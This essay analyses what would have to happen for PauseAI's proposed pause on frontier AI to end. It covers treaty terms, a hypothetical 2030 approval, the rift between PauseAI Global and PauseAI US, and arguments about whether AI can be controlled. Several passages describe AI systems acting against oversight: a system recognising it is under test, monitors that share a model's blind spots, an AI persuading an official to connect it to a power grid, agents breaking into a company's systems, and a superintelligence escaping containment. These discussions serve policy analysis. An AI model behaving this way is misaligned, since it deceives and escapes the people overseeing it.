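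These meanings would conflict under a treaty between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval for those above 10²². An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They chose a small council partly because fewer parties can change the rules faster. They concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they see a greater risk of it in the current race.

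If that council approved a superintelligence, the decision would pass PauseAI's negative test, because an international body would have consented and no single company or country would be in control. But only one of the two governments would have faced a free election, and the two countries have about a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else would live with the result without having had a vote. PauseAI's 2026 veto for a large enough coalition of signatories could help them if the two powers agreed to be bound by it.

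Choosing the specification raises the same problem inside the technical half. Somebody has to decide what the proof treats as harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that to collective deliberation. Ammann still lists as an open question how to combine the views of people who disagree about acceptable risks. The US and Chinese governments could probably agree that an AI must not help anyone make smallpox. They would find it much harder to agree on what counts as harmful political persuasion and might leave it out of the specification, in which case a system could meet the specification perfectly while changing how people vote.

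### A laboratory with an aligned system in 2030

Suppose PauseAI's treaty is in force by 2028, and in 2030 an American laboratory asks to deploy a system that it claims is aligned. The laboratory could have trained the system legally only if the agency had already accepted some guarantee. On a generous reading of the rule, the agency might have allowed training on sealed computers because the laboratory had proved that nothing could get out. The agency must now decide whether to let anyone use the system. Its staff would examine the system and presumably bring in independent red teams. The agreement of outside scientists would matter too, because PauseAI wants a broad consensus before the pause ends.

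The laboratory begins with ten million test conversations, none of which led to serious harm. If these were a fair sample, the examiners could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is below about three in ten million. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 cases of serious harm daily. The system may also have detected that it was being tested. PauseAI's rule prevents the agency from relying on this evidence alone.

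The laboratory then estimates a 1% chance each year that the system attempts something catastrophic, and a 1% chance that each of two monitors misses the attempt. It multiplies the three figures to get an annual risk of one in a million. The examiners find that both monitors are copies of the same model. If the two always miss the same attempts, the second adds no protection and the annual risk is one in ten thousand, or about 1% over a century. The agency cannot determine from PauseAI's texts whether to accept either figure.

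Finally, the laboratory supplies a proof that the system cannot open an unauthorized network connection or order DNA from a list of dangerous sequences. Several independent checkers confirm the proof within hours, and the examiners spend the next year reviewing the world model and the definitions. They might still miss that the system could persuade an official to connect it to a power grid, which the specification does not forbid. If they did, the safety half of the condition would not be met, even though every theorem was true.

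The political half of the condition could go unmet even if the science was sound. If only the laboratory could change the system's instructions, the system would fail PauseAI's test, and transferring that power to the American government would only move it from one company to one country. Joint control with China would satisfy the wording, but other signatories might veto the deployment because they had no say over the system's values. Approval would not be enough either, because PauseAI demands that such systems be *kept* under democratic control. If governments wanted to shut the system down in 2035 but couldn't because hospitals and banks had come to depend on it, they would have lost control of a system they had approved.

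Even an unqualified approval might not end the pause, because it would show only that one laboratory had built one system safely. Its competitors might not know how to do the same, and publishing the method could help them copy the capabilities without the safeguards.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter condition, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong public "buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described it in its newsletter. A poll published alongside the statement found that 64% of American adults broadly agreed with it and 5% favoured the status quo.

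The Statement covers less than PauseAI's demand because it doesn't restrict frontier systems that are nowhere near superintelligence. Its tests are also easier to check, since surveys can measure whether scientists agree and whether the public approves, though the Statement doesn't specify which public or how large a majority. Neither test requires proof. The test of scientific agreement is stricter than PauseAI's wording in one way, since scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not merely that people know how. They might believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it.

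Public buy-in and democratic control can each exist without the other. A company could win over the public while keeping sole control of its superintelligence, which would satisfy the Statement but not PauseAI's condition. An elected coalition could control a system that most people had never wanted, which might meet PauseAI's condition but would not satisfy the Statement.

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, criticized the Statement soon after it appeared. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about waiting until someone had proved it safe, because he couldn't see how the necessary research would continue under the ban. He also feared that enforcing the ban would take a global body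 with almost unchecked power. Mowshowitz had signed the Statement and defended it, but he doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Ball's worry about research applies more strongly to PauseAI, because its ban begins at much weaker systems. PauseAI answers that the agency can approve some runs for research. That helps only if the agency accepts weaker evidence than the guarantee the research is meant to produce, and the treaty measure as PauseAI wrote it makes no such exception.

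## How PauseAI Global and PauseAI US present the goal

The treaty text with its guarantees and vetoes is PauseAI Global's alone. PauseAI US states its own demand in a sentence or two in its public profiles. On a site that collects donations for charities, it demands a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed". On Idealist, where nonprofits look for staff and volunteers, it calls its proposal simple: don't build powerful AI systems until "we know how to keep them safe". Its profile for a volunteering network repeats this and adds that it wants governments to regulate chips, presumably because training a frontier model requires large numbers of them.

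These sentences leave open who should be in control. In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile in which she described her organization's work, Elmore wrote of a treaty to pause frontier AI "until representative oversight can be put in place" and further development can be done safely. The introduction to *Das Rennen um Superintelligenz bedroht die Menschheit*, a German interview with Holmes, summarizes her position similarly, as wanting binding treaties and democratic control that corporate interests and great-power rivalry don't override.

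PauseAI Global states its goal most briefly on its page about how it expects to succeed, where it asks for a global halt to frontier AI development.

| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Frontier AI development | Frontier AI development, or "powerful AI systems" |
| Instrument | An international treaty, with an agency to approve training and deployment | An international treaty, and government regulation of chips |
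| Until when | Until "we know how to do it safely" | "Until it is safe to proceed", or until "we know how to keep them safe" |
| Who must be in control | The public, through "democratic control"; no single company or country | "Representative oversight", in Elmore's profile; the shorter versions leave this out |

Both organizations want an international treaty, and neither sets an end date for the pause. They differ in how much they leave the reader to interpret. "Safe to proceed" could cover politics as well as engineering. If two governments were ready to fight over the first superintelligence, proceeding might be unsafe even with a perfect method of alignment. But a supporter who worries only about accidents could take the phrase to mean that the pause ends once the engineering is sound, whoever owns the resulting AI.

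"Representative oversight" also sounds easier to achieve than "democratic control". The US Congress oversees the armed forces by questioning officials and voting on budgets, but it doesn't command them. A company could in principle run a superintelligence day to day while elected representatives inspected it and could order it shut down. This might count as oversight but would probably break PauseAI Global's rule that no single company may control such a system. One sentence in a profile is weak evidence, though, and Elmore may have meant the same thing as her Dutch counterparts.

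### What "or unless" adds

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI Global's aim in different words in their 2026 appeal to donors. They called preventing catastrophe the ultimate goal, and wrote that nobody should build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to make it safe and keep it "under control". They described a pause on advanced general-purpose AI as the movement's public demand.

Telling a teenager that she may not drive until she passes a test suggests that she will eventually pass. By adding "or unless", da Rui and Fournes removed the similar suggestion that somebody will eventually learn to control a superintelligence. PauseAI had removed the word "temporary" from its statement for a similar reason the year before. Adding "or unless" doesn't make the rule stricter, since a pause whose condition nobody can meet lasts forever anyway.

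Da Rui and Fournes's sentence also leaves open whether people should build superintelligence once they know how to control it. They wrote only that people should not build it without that knowledge. Someone who thinks humanity should never build superintelligence, however safe, can therefore agree with every word. She would have more trouble with a "pause until" something happens, since that pause ends when the thing happens.

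Read literally, the sentence covers only superintelligence, while the pause would stop much weaker systems too. Da Rui and Fournes explain this difference by saying that a pause buys time for humanity to come to grips with the problem. The sentence also has "under control" where PauseAI's other texts have "democratic control", so a company with perfect control of its own superintelligence would satisfy it. The wording is probably just shorthand, since elsewhere in the essay they object that the laboratories are racing without democratic consent and don't worry enough about concentrated power, or about what an aligned system should be aligned to.

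More importantly, PauseAI Global now describes the pause as a means rather than its goal. When PauseAI announced its funding from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, it said its goal was to work towards a global pause, and that this had not changed since Meindertsma founded the group. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and say that PauseAI would back a better means of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. PauseAI Global could therefore stop asking for the pause even if nobody had met the condition for lifting it. For example, if governments found a reliable way to prevent superintelligence while allowing all weaker AI, PauseAI could accept that instead of a broad halt, even though alignment would be no closer to being solved.

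The older treaty comparisons on PauseAI's website, however, are to bans rather than pauses. To show that an international halt is possible, PauseAI cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments wanted to get rid of these things, not wait for safe versions. The examples support PauseAI's claim that countries can agree to give up a technology, but they offer no precedent for the harder task of agreeing when to allow it again.

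### Lesser measures

Both organizations welcome measures that fall well short of a pause, but they describe the connection differently.

PauseAI US tells donors that it doesn't need to win the treaty to do good. It expects to have most of its effect by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme, and so "making more moderate AI Safety measures more possible". For example, industry can attack a reporting requirement as extreme if nobody is asking for more, but the same requirement starts to look like a compromise once crowds outside a legislature are demanding an international halt. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a conference for pause campaigners, also lists shifting the Overton window and treaty advocacy as parts of the strategy. The attendee left thinking the approach was more reasonable than expected.

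Much of the everyday work fits this expectation. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, the organization asks for volunteers who know something about AI governance and can give five to ten hours a week, and it expects grassroots pressure on lawmakers to be pivotal. Members of the House of Representatives can vote on bills but can't negotiate treaties or vote to ratify them, so pressure on them is more likely to produce an ordinary law than an international agreement, at least at first.

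Da Rui and Fournes see lesser measures mainly as steps toward the pause. They think politicians already hear good arguments from policy experts but lack a body of voters who care. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at their conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They argue that if enough organized voters backed sympathetic politicians, those politicians could act without too much political risk, and some governments would start to treat AI safety as a matter of national security. As more countries adopted their own rules, the others would find it harder to hold out. A shocking event might then make a binding treaty possible for a short time.

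They list five things that would have to be in place by then: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework ready to use, and the capacity to turn a crisis into political action. PauseAI would work on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, and leave elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organizations. This division of labour may explain why the essay has so little about the terms of the pause, but somebody still has to decide what would count as safe enough.

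According to da Rui and Fournes, the voters PauseAI organizes would help any serious safety policy, even if the pause never came. A small example comes from 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. PauseAI reports that its American volunteers, among others, contacted their senators to get the provision removed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Given that margin, PauseAI's letters probably didn't decide the result, but volunteers who want a global halt were still working to preserve states' power to pass much milder rules.

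These lesser measures could also weaken the pressure for a treaty, because a government that had just passed a law on testing might tell voters that it had dealt with AI. Da Rui and Fournes don't expect voters to be satisfied so easily if a movement keeps them organized and they remember the issue at the next election. This is plausible for committed members, but less so for people who sent one email using a ready-made form.

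### Is the pause a goal or a bargaining position?

PauseAI US's message to donors can look like an admission that its call for a pause is a bargaining position, like a union's request for a 10% rise when it hopes for 4%. If most of the benefit will come from moderate measures, perhaps the organization would be content with those, and its condition for ending the pause is a detail of a policy it never expects to get.

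What a group wants can easily differ from where it expects to have the most effect. For example, a campaign might raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point and the chance of a weaker law by ten. If the treaty would do five times as much good as the law, the campaign's expected effect through the law is twice its expected effect through the treaty, but the campaigners would still choose the treaty if offered it. PauseAI US says that it considers its treaty the best solution and advocates it straightforwardly, which is hard to read as an admission that it is asking for more than it wants.

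A bargaining position also works only if the other side thinks you might hold out for it, so the union would be foolish to print its real target in a leaflet the employer can read. Shifting the Overton window doesn't require such secrecy. People who get used to hearing a serious case for a pause may find a milder law more acceptable, even if the campaigners have said they expect this. The message to donors is therefore weak evidence of a bluff.

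*Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post from inside the PauseAI movement about its break with effective altruism, gives a further reason to take the demand literally. It argues that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a halt to new capabilities, with outside regulators who have real power. On that view, moderate measures can't replace a pause because they don't stop the race that prevents people from finding out how to build AI safely. Someone who believes this might gratefully accept a weaker law but wouldn't see it as settling the matter.

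PauseAI Global chose the pause as its goal partly because it is easy to organize around. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand that it can defend. Some bad policies are easy to organize around too, but Da Rui and Fournes also think that the pause gains time more directly than any other means now available. The treaty they describe has ways of checking compliance and a permanent body to enforce it. They seem to want an actual pause, not just a slogan, for as long as they know of nothing better.

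In September 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many readers in AI safety, reported in *Open Thread 451* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had agreed to "pace the frontier". A campaign that only wanted to slow the companies down could reasonably claim this as most of what it had asked for. Neither PauseAI Global nor PauseAI US could claim the same under its own wording, because development would continue, only more slowly, and a promise by four executives does not show that anyone knows how to build these systems safely or that the public controls them.

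When a pause seemed politically hopeless, campaigners could reasonably leave the condition for lifting it vague and concentrate on getting people to listen. That excuse is weaker now that company heads talk about slowing down and American politicians have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, because somebody is more likely to take the demand seriously and ask how the pause would end. "Until it is safe to proceed" works well as a slogan, but a treaty would need much more detail.

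### The break of 2026

PauseAI Global used to present the American organization as part of its own network. On its website, it named PauseAI US as an example of the national organizations that had grown out of the original group and ran their own campaigns. According to an older description of PauseAI's structure, national groups are responsible for strategy in their own countries and typically have their own legal entities, and their leaders meet regularly. PauseAI US therefore had a good deal of independence while sharing the PauseAI name in public.

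In 2026 PauseAI Global published a letter in which it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The split was still recent news in mid-September. The disendorsement applied to the leaders, and PauseAI Global told supporters, including those in the United States, that it looked forward to working with them.

PauseAI Global's reasons were about conduct. It wrote that it supports pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also argued that vilifying people whom the movement wants to "bring to the table" would not win them over, and that a campaign that relied on shaming would not become broad or last long. It thought that the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind and would support a pause if campaigners could show it to be the better path, and that campaigners should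 therefore make it easy for people to change their minds.

The letter mentions the pause as something that supporters of both organizations want and that others might come to want. In the passages that readers argued over, PauseAI Global never accused PauseAI US of seeking a different kind of pause, or of wanting it to last too long or end too soon. The split is therefore poor evidence of a disagreement about the condition for lifting the pause.

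PauseAI Global had made a similar argument before. After attacks on Altman and his home, it published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which condemned the violence as morally wrong and described the movement's members as open, respectful and acting in good faith. Da Rui and Fournes added a theory of how movements succeed, borrowed from the strategist Bill Moyer. He held that a lasting movement needs four kinds of people: ordinary citizens who understand the problem, organizers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue from the margins. Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the organizers. Its protests are meant to show politicians how many serious voters care, and they fear that a group of organizers would lose its credibility if the public mistook them for rebels.

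Elmore, by contrast, has written publicly that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that people can't deliver this criticism nicely over tea. The title of one of her essays refers to the Judean People's Front, from *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, in which rebel groups with almost identical names hate each other more than they hate the Romans. One sceptical reader summarized her case for confrontation as follows: the situation is an emergency, people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, an angry exchange can prompt someone to start changing their mind, and public criticism brings in donations and recruits.

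Readers of PauseAI Global's letter were divided. Several who disliked Elmore's manner still thought the rule against judging character went too far, because people need to be able to say they don't trust an executive who has broken promises about safety, which is a judgement of his character based on his actions. Others thought an organization should state what someone did and leave the verdict to individuals, because its members will repeat what it says and can't all know whether the verdict is fair. That seems the better rule for PauseAI Global, which speaks for chapters in many countries, and it would still let a campaigner say that a company had broken its word. Readers also disagreed about whether confrontation works. Some pointed to the idea that a radical wing makes moderates look more acceptable, while another doubted that moral condemnation had done much for animal advocacy, the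 field Elmore came from.

The quarrel could affect how a pause ends, though neither side seems to have been arguing about that. PauseAI wants broad agreement that people know how to build frontier AI safely, and many of the best-placed judges are current or former employees of AI companies. A movement that sees them as potential allies might give some weight to their assurances that development can safely resume, while one that sees their work as a serious wrong would have good reason to discount those assurances and might want all the evidence to come from outsiders. Two groups with the same written condition could then disagree about whether it had been met.

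PauseAI US has so far kept its name and executive director. Astral Codex Ten sided with PauseAI Global but didn't tell Americans to avoid PauseAI US. It suggested that they ask PauseAI Global about its progress in expanding into the United States, join PauseAI US despite its faults, or try StopTheRace, a smaller group it liked.

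## The case that the pause is temporary

Some of PauseAI's supporters want people to build advanced AI eventually, because they expect it to bring enormous benefits. They want a pause first to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems and governments time to set up institutions to oversee them. They would consider a permanent pause a great loss, though better than a catastrophe.

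### Who wants to restart

Joseph Miller said he would accept ending a pause if each new GPT carried about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, "given the benefits of AI". He was answering a question in the comments under *Why I'm doing PauseAI*, his 2024 post urging readers to join that May's protests. That was roughly his guess at the risk from GPT-5, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release that model and then stop. He was very optimistic about what an aligned AGI could do, and thought a cure for ageing was worth some risk. He stressed that this was his own view and that PauseAI didn't require its supporters to share particular beliefs.

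Miller would accept a small risk, but PauseAI's treaty measure would require a guarantee. He might therefore want to restart AI development while the treaty he had marched for still forbade it.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argues for a pause to buy time but doesn't promise that AI development would restart. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said that developers can't control the technology and "we need time to figure out how to control it". In an email printed in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), she said that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed, governments might put effective regulations in place, or people would at least stay alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. Only the first two outcomes would lead to a restart. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*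 (2026), she compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, which people should stop first and might later take "somewhere cool". She thought there might "possibly, maybe" be a way to build beneficial superintelligence in the future.

Liron Shapira, who calls himself a member in good standing of PauseAI US, likes today's AI but could still want the pause to last forever. He told Elmore that AI had become hugely more useful to him between 2022 and early 2026, and that he would gladly keep what it could already do. He compared further progress to shuffleboard, where each push may win more points or send the piece over the edge and lose them all. But he also said he hoped that people would "never get" to self-improving superintelligence. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) claimed that the outcome would be lethal "even with aligned ASI" (artificial superintelligence).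 Someone who believes that has no obvious reason to end the pause as soon as researchers solve alignment.

### How it differs from other pauses

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. He sorted their positions into five groups, one against any pause and four for pauses that would end in different ways.

| Type of pause | What would end it | Main weakness, according to Alexander |
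|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | A fixed period, such as six months | Progress may jump when the pause ends, and rivals can catch up meanwhile |
| Surgical pause | The leader has almost used up its lead over less careful rivals | Nobody may know when danger is close or how big the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Regulators are ready to check new models | An AI might deceive the regulators, or do harm during testing |
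| Total stop | Nothing planned | Better chips and algorithms eventually make training too cheap to prevent |

The surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the best models to study. If the West were about to build a dangerous system and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. A leading laboratory could pause this way alone.

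A pause until people know how to build AI safely doesn't quite match any of these. It could begin at once, like the simple pause, and last as long as a total stop. It is closest to the regulatory pause, but that could end once an agency had staff and rules, even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment. Alexander treated a total stop as the background to Elmore's contribution to the debate. Elmore objected that he had relied too much on opponents for his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. Her complaint seems fair, because her long pause could end through regulation or successful research, or never end.

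Alexander also reported that most participants expected any pause to be temporary, partly because they expected it to fail. Once people could train a dangerous model on a laptop, few governments would be willing to take the measures needed to enforce a pause. He tried a forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity, roughly the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control, in 2040. Even by severely restricting everyone's computing power in the model, he could delay it only to 2070. If he was right, supporters of a temporary pause can't wait indefinitely for the science, because researchers would have perhaps thirty years to finish it before AI progress resumed anyway.

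### The cost of never restarting

Miller's hopes for aligned AI are common even among people who want to stop AI development. On Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that a superintelligence people could steer might bring more abundance and flourishing than would be possible without it. His organization drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon, so he had no reason to exaggerate its potential benefits.

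PauseAI also considers the loss of these benefits a drawback, and says that without AI, people might face other existential threats that AI could have helped them avoid. Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50% chance that without it, humanity would die out in the next hundred years, probably through engineered diseases, or fall into severe decline. The two figures aren't really comparable, since societies can recover from decline. Alexander still thought a short, carefully designed pause could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers, so he didn't conclude that companies should race ahead. Elmore replied that he should consider the possibility that alignment never happens. In that case, there would be no safe superintelligence to rescue a declining civilization.

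A simple calculation shows how much waiting could cost. About 61 million people died in 2023. Suppose, very generously, that aligned AI would prevent every death. A year's delay would then cost about 61 million lives. If the 14% chance of disaster in PauseAI's FAQ means that everyone dies, the expected loss among 8 billion people is 1.12 billion lives. A pause that removed the whole risk would therefore be worth a delay of up to

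0.14 × 8 billion ÷ 61 million ≈ 18 years

If the pause only halved the risk, the figure would be about nine years. Judged only by these deaths, a ten-year pause could be a good choice, but a permanent ban would be a terrible one if safe AI were possible.

The result changes if future generations count too, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Miller leaned this way, guessing that a lower risk of extinction would outweigh almost any gains from AI over the next thousand years, since humanity could have a vast amount of time afterwards to enjoy them. He is keen on advanced AI, but his reasoning would justify waiting for centuries. The benefits of AI are therefore a good reason to restart eventually, but not necessarily soon.

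### Why a known way out might help

A ban should also be easier to accept if it ends once a known condition is met. A company that builds frontier AI can respond to any ban by obeying, lobbying for repeal or cheating, but a conditional ban also gives it a reason to fund safety research, because solving the safety problem would let it resume building. A government could tell voters that it was postponing new medicines rather than giving them up.

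David Manheim, who favoured a negotiated moratorium, argued in the discussion under Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) for allowing systems that developers had shown to be safe. He thought this would do less damage to AI's uses than a complete ban. He was "all for" safe and economically useful AGI, but admitted that the bar for proving safety was higher than anyone then thought feasible.

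There isn't much evidence that saying when a pause would end wins people over. One example is *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, which calls a ban lasting until there is a "convincing and science-backed way of bounding the risks" probably good, even with fairly weak enforcement at first and no limits on better chips. But bounding the risks is easier than proving a system safe. A company that thinks nobody can meet PauseAI's condition would have little reason to treat a conditional ban differently from a permanent one.

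In reply to Bostrom's worry about a lasting taboo on AI, PauseAI argued that a treaty should state the condition for ending the pause. People in 2060 could then point to that condition to show that the treaty's drafters had meant development to resume. Matthew Barnett gave reasons for Bostrom's worry in the 2023 debate. Governments kept some moratoria they had meant to be temporary, such as those on nuclear tests above ground and various kinds of genetic engineering. In some countries, nuclear regulators became so strict that power plant construction almost ceased for decades.

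Manheim doubted that governments would keep a policy forever once everyone agreed it was irrelevant, but people might never agree on that. Belrose predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. A stated condition could prevent this only if both sides could tell when it had been met. PauseAI's condition isn't that precise, and the veto in its 2026 proposal adds to the uncertainty. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars to meet the condition would want to know what counted as success and who could still block the decision.

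The condition does help PauseAI answer the objection that a pause might give careless companies time to catch up with today's leaders, some of whose founders at least worried about safety. PauseAI concedes that this would be a fair criticism of a pause with a set end date. But if no company can restart without showing that its system is safe, a careless one gains little by catching up. This answer assumes that regulators can tell which companies have really made their systems safe.

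### Can safety research advance during a pause?

The extra time from a pause is useful only if researchers can learn something during it. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that they would learn very little. Engineers seldom get a complicated system right on the first attempt, so they watch what it does, correct it and try again. She thought a pause would break this cycle by confining researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view most of the theory they produced was useless or misleading. She thought a pause would bring back the same kind of "winter". Safety experiments would also need government approval, which would slow them down.

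Ariel Kwiatkowski, an AI researcher, made the objection more strongly in *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* (2024). He argued that without a "reference AI" to work from, researchers would need a method general enough for any conceivable AI, which he thought impossible. He noted that someone working on alignment in the 1990s would not have studied language models. He preferred to keep building AI, learn from it, and stop if it came close to being dangerous before people knew how to make it safe. He thought that point was far away because language models would never become capable agents.

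That prediction now looks wrong. Kwiatkowski doubted that any later GPT of the same kind would pass his test, which was to find, download and install Blender, a 3D graphics program, and then make a sphere in it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did something much harder, and researchers now have the kind of reference AI he said they lacked. His argument had another weakness. He expected any AI that killed everyone to be very different from current models, in which case practising on slightly better versions of those models might not have taught researchers much about it.

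Belrose's argument is also weaker against a pause that starts now than against one that had started in 2023. Existing models would remain available, so researchers could keep studying systems much more capable than GPT-4.

Several readers challenged the objection when it first appeared, though none can be identified as a PauseAI supporter. One told Belrose that the failure of the older theory didn't show that newer methods work, since both could fail. Training a model to answer politely might change the character it plays without changing what it aims at. A reader of Kwiatkowski's post compared research during a pause to working out Newton's laws and the rocket equation before building a rocket. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. That suggests they weren't short of material in 2023, but they were too few to settle the question,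 and he wanted a broader survey.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The British programme Safeguarded AI dropped its plan to develop specialized AI because its director expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. AI systems also helped find faults in Lean, the software that checks many mathematical proofs. Better models evidently help with safety research, so a pause in 2023 might have delayed some of this work, as Belrose would expect. A pause now would let researchers keep the tools they already have, but it is much less clear whether those tools would be enough to complete the safety research. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in far more capable systems, researchers might understand every existing model and still be unprepared for those systems.

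PauseAI's proposal to allow approved research runs would answer part of the objection, but it makes Belrose's point about permission more serious. With a threshold as low as a billion parameters, a university team might have to apply before training even a small model to test an idea. PauseAI suggests that if researchers couldn't make enough progress this way, people could try to increase human intelligence through other technologies. That might work, but a pause that depended on it could easily last for generations.

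Elmore told Shapira in reply that nearly all technical safety work now takes place inside AI companies or depends on their permission to examine the models. She thinks researchers need outside regulation "to even be able to work on the problem". But even without a pause, governments could require companies to give researchers access, and a pause wouldn't guarantee that access, since the companies would still own the models.

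More time might also help with problems that remain after alignment. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that people can't leave all of these problems to an aligned superintelligence. If its values are fixed, people have to settle the relevant moral questions before building it. If it lets people change its goals, it will obey whoever controls it, so it matters who that is. Work on either problem doesn't obviously require a larger model.

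Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. Each further year of development gives safety researchers better models to study but may also bring the first system that nobody can control. PauseAI follows the AI researcher Stuart Russell's advice to treat an uncertain deadline as if it were the earliest one possible. His advice is more persuasive to people who think disaster is likely. In the discussion under her essay, Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2%. Elmore said in 2026 that her chance of doom was probably 50 to 60%. With estimates that far apart, they could agree on how much a pause would slow safety research and still disagree about whether to have one.

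## The case that the pause should never end

Some people want the pause to last forever because they think nobody can make a superintelligence safe. Others want a permanent pause because they think nobody should build one even if somebody could make it safe. The first group can support PauseAI's demand as it stands, because PauseAI has written that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. The second group wants more than PauseAI asks for, since they would reject even a safe superintelligence under full democratic control.

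### Can people control what they can't understand?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, summarizes his reasoning in the *Scientific American* article "AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence." Yampolskiy reasons that people don't understand how today's AI systems work, and can't reliably predict what the systems will do or verify those predictions. All this gets harder as the systems get smarter. People can't control something they can neither understand nor predict, so they won't be able to control a superintelligence.

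The premise about understanding is largely true of current models. Any explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves out most of a model's billions of numbers, and what it omits could matter. But control doesn't always require a full explanation. Anaesthetists can't fully explain how their drugs cause unconsciousness, yet they can usually tell when a patient is unconscious. The comparison fails for an AI that is trying to fool its examiners, because patients rarely try to deceive their anaesthetists.

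The premise about prediction is weaker than it looks, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In a 2023 op-ed warning about superintelligence, Barten and Meindertsma wrote that nobody can predict which moves the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen will play, but people can predict that they will lose to him. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals would have a fair idea of where it would end up, though finding out those goals is the hard part.

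Turing's result rules out a general method for sorting programs into safe and unsafe ones, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Similarly, no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop running, but it is obvious that a program that only prints one word will stop. A superintelligence would be nothing like that program, though, and its ability to keep learning might itself prevent anyone from verifying that it is safe.

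Hunt adds that any safeguard will work only with some probability, and that a superintelligence would exploit the tiniest hole. He put this to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, who replied that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are "good enough". Hunt is right about safeguards meant to contain a superintelligence that is trying to escape, because a lock that fails against one method in a million is useless against a prisoner who can try a million methods. But a superintelligence with the intended aims wouldn't be looking for a hole. If a training method had a 99.9% chance of producing those aims, the remaining 0.1% would be a real risk, but it wouldn't grow just because the system was clever.

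Yampolskiy seems less certain than Hunt that AI can't be controlled. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt thought two in a trillion was more likely. A 2% chance is too small to rely on, but it still leaves control possible.

Even if all these replies succeed, Yampolskiy's argument is still a problem for PauseAI, because PauseAI's condition is about what people know. If a laboratory found a way to build a safe superintelligence but nobody could verify that it was safe, the pause would have to continue. PauseAI goes about as far as Yampolskiy does on its website, where it states that nobody understands how AI models work or can predict their behaviour, and that "nobody will be able to control them". This line summarises a longer page and probably simplifies it, but taken literally it means that the pause can never end.

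### Has a less intelligent species ever stayed in charge?

In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023), Greg Colbourn argues for a global stop to frontier AI and quotes Yampolskiy's view that a lower intelligence can't control a higher one indefinitely. To support this view, Colbourn asks when a more intelligent species has ever indefinitely controlled a less intelligent one, but humans do this with sheep. He clearly meant to ask when a less intelligent species has controlled a more intelligent one, and there is no obvious example of that.

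But the record consists of a single case, since only humans have ever been so far ahead of every other species. More importantly, no other species designed humans, whereas AI developers can choose their systems' goals, test early versions, and switch off the ones that behave badly, at least while the systems are weak. Developers may do this badly, but what happened to chimpanzees is poor evidence of whether they will.

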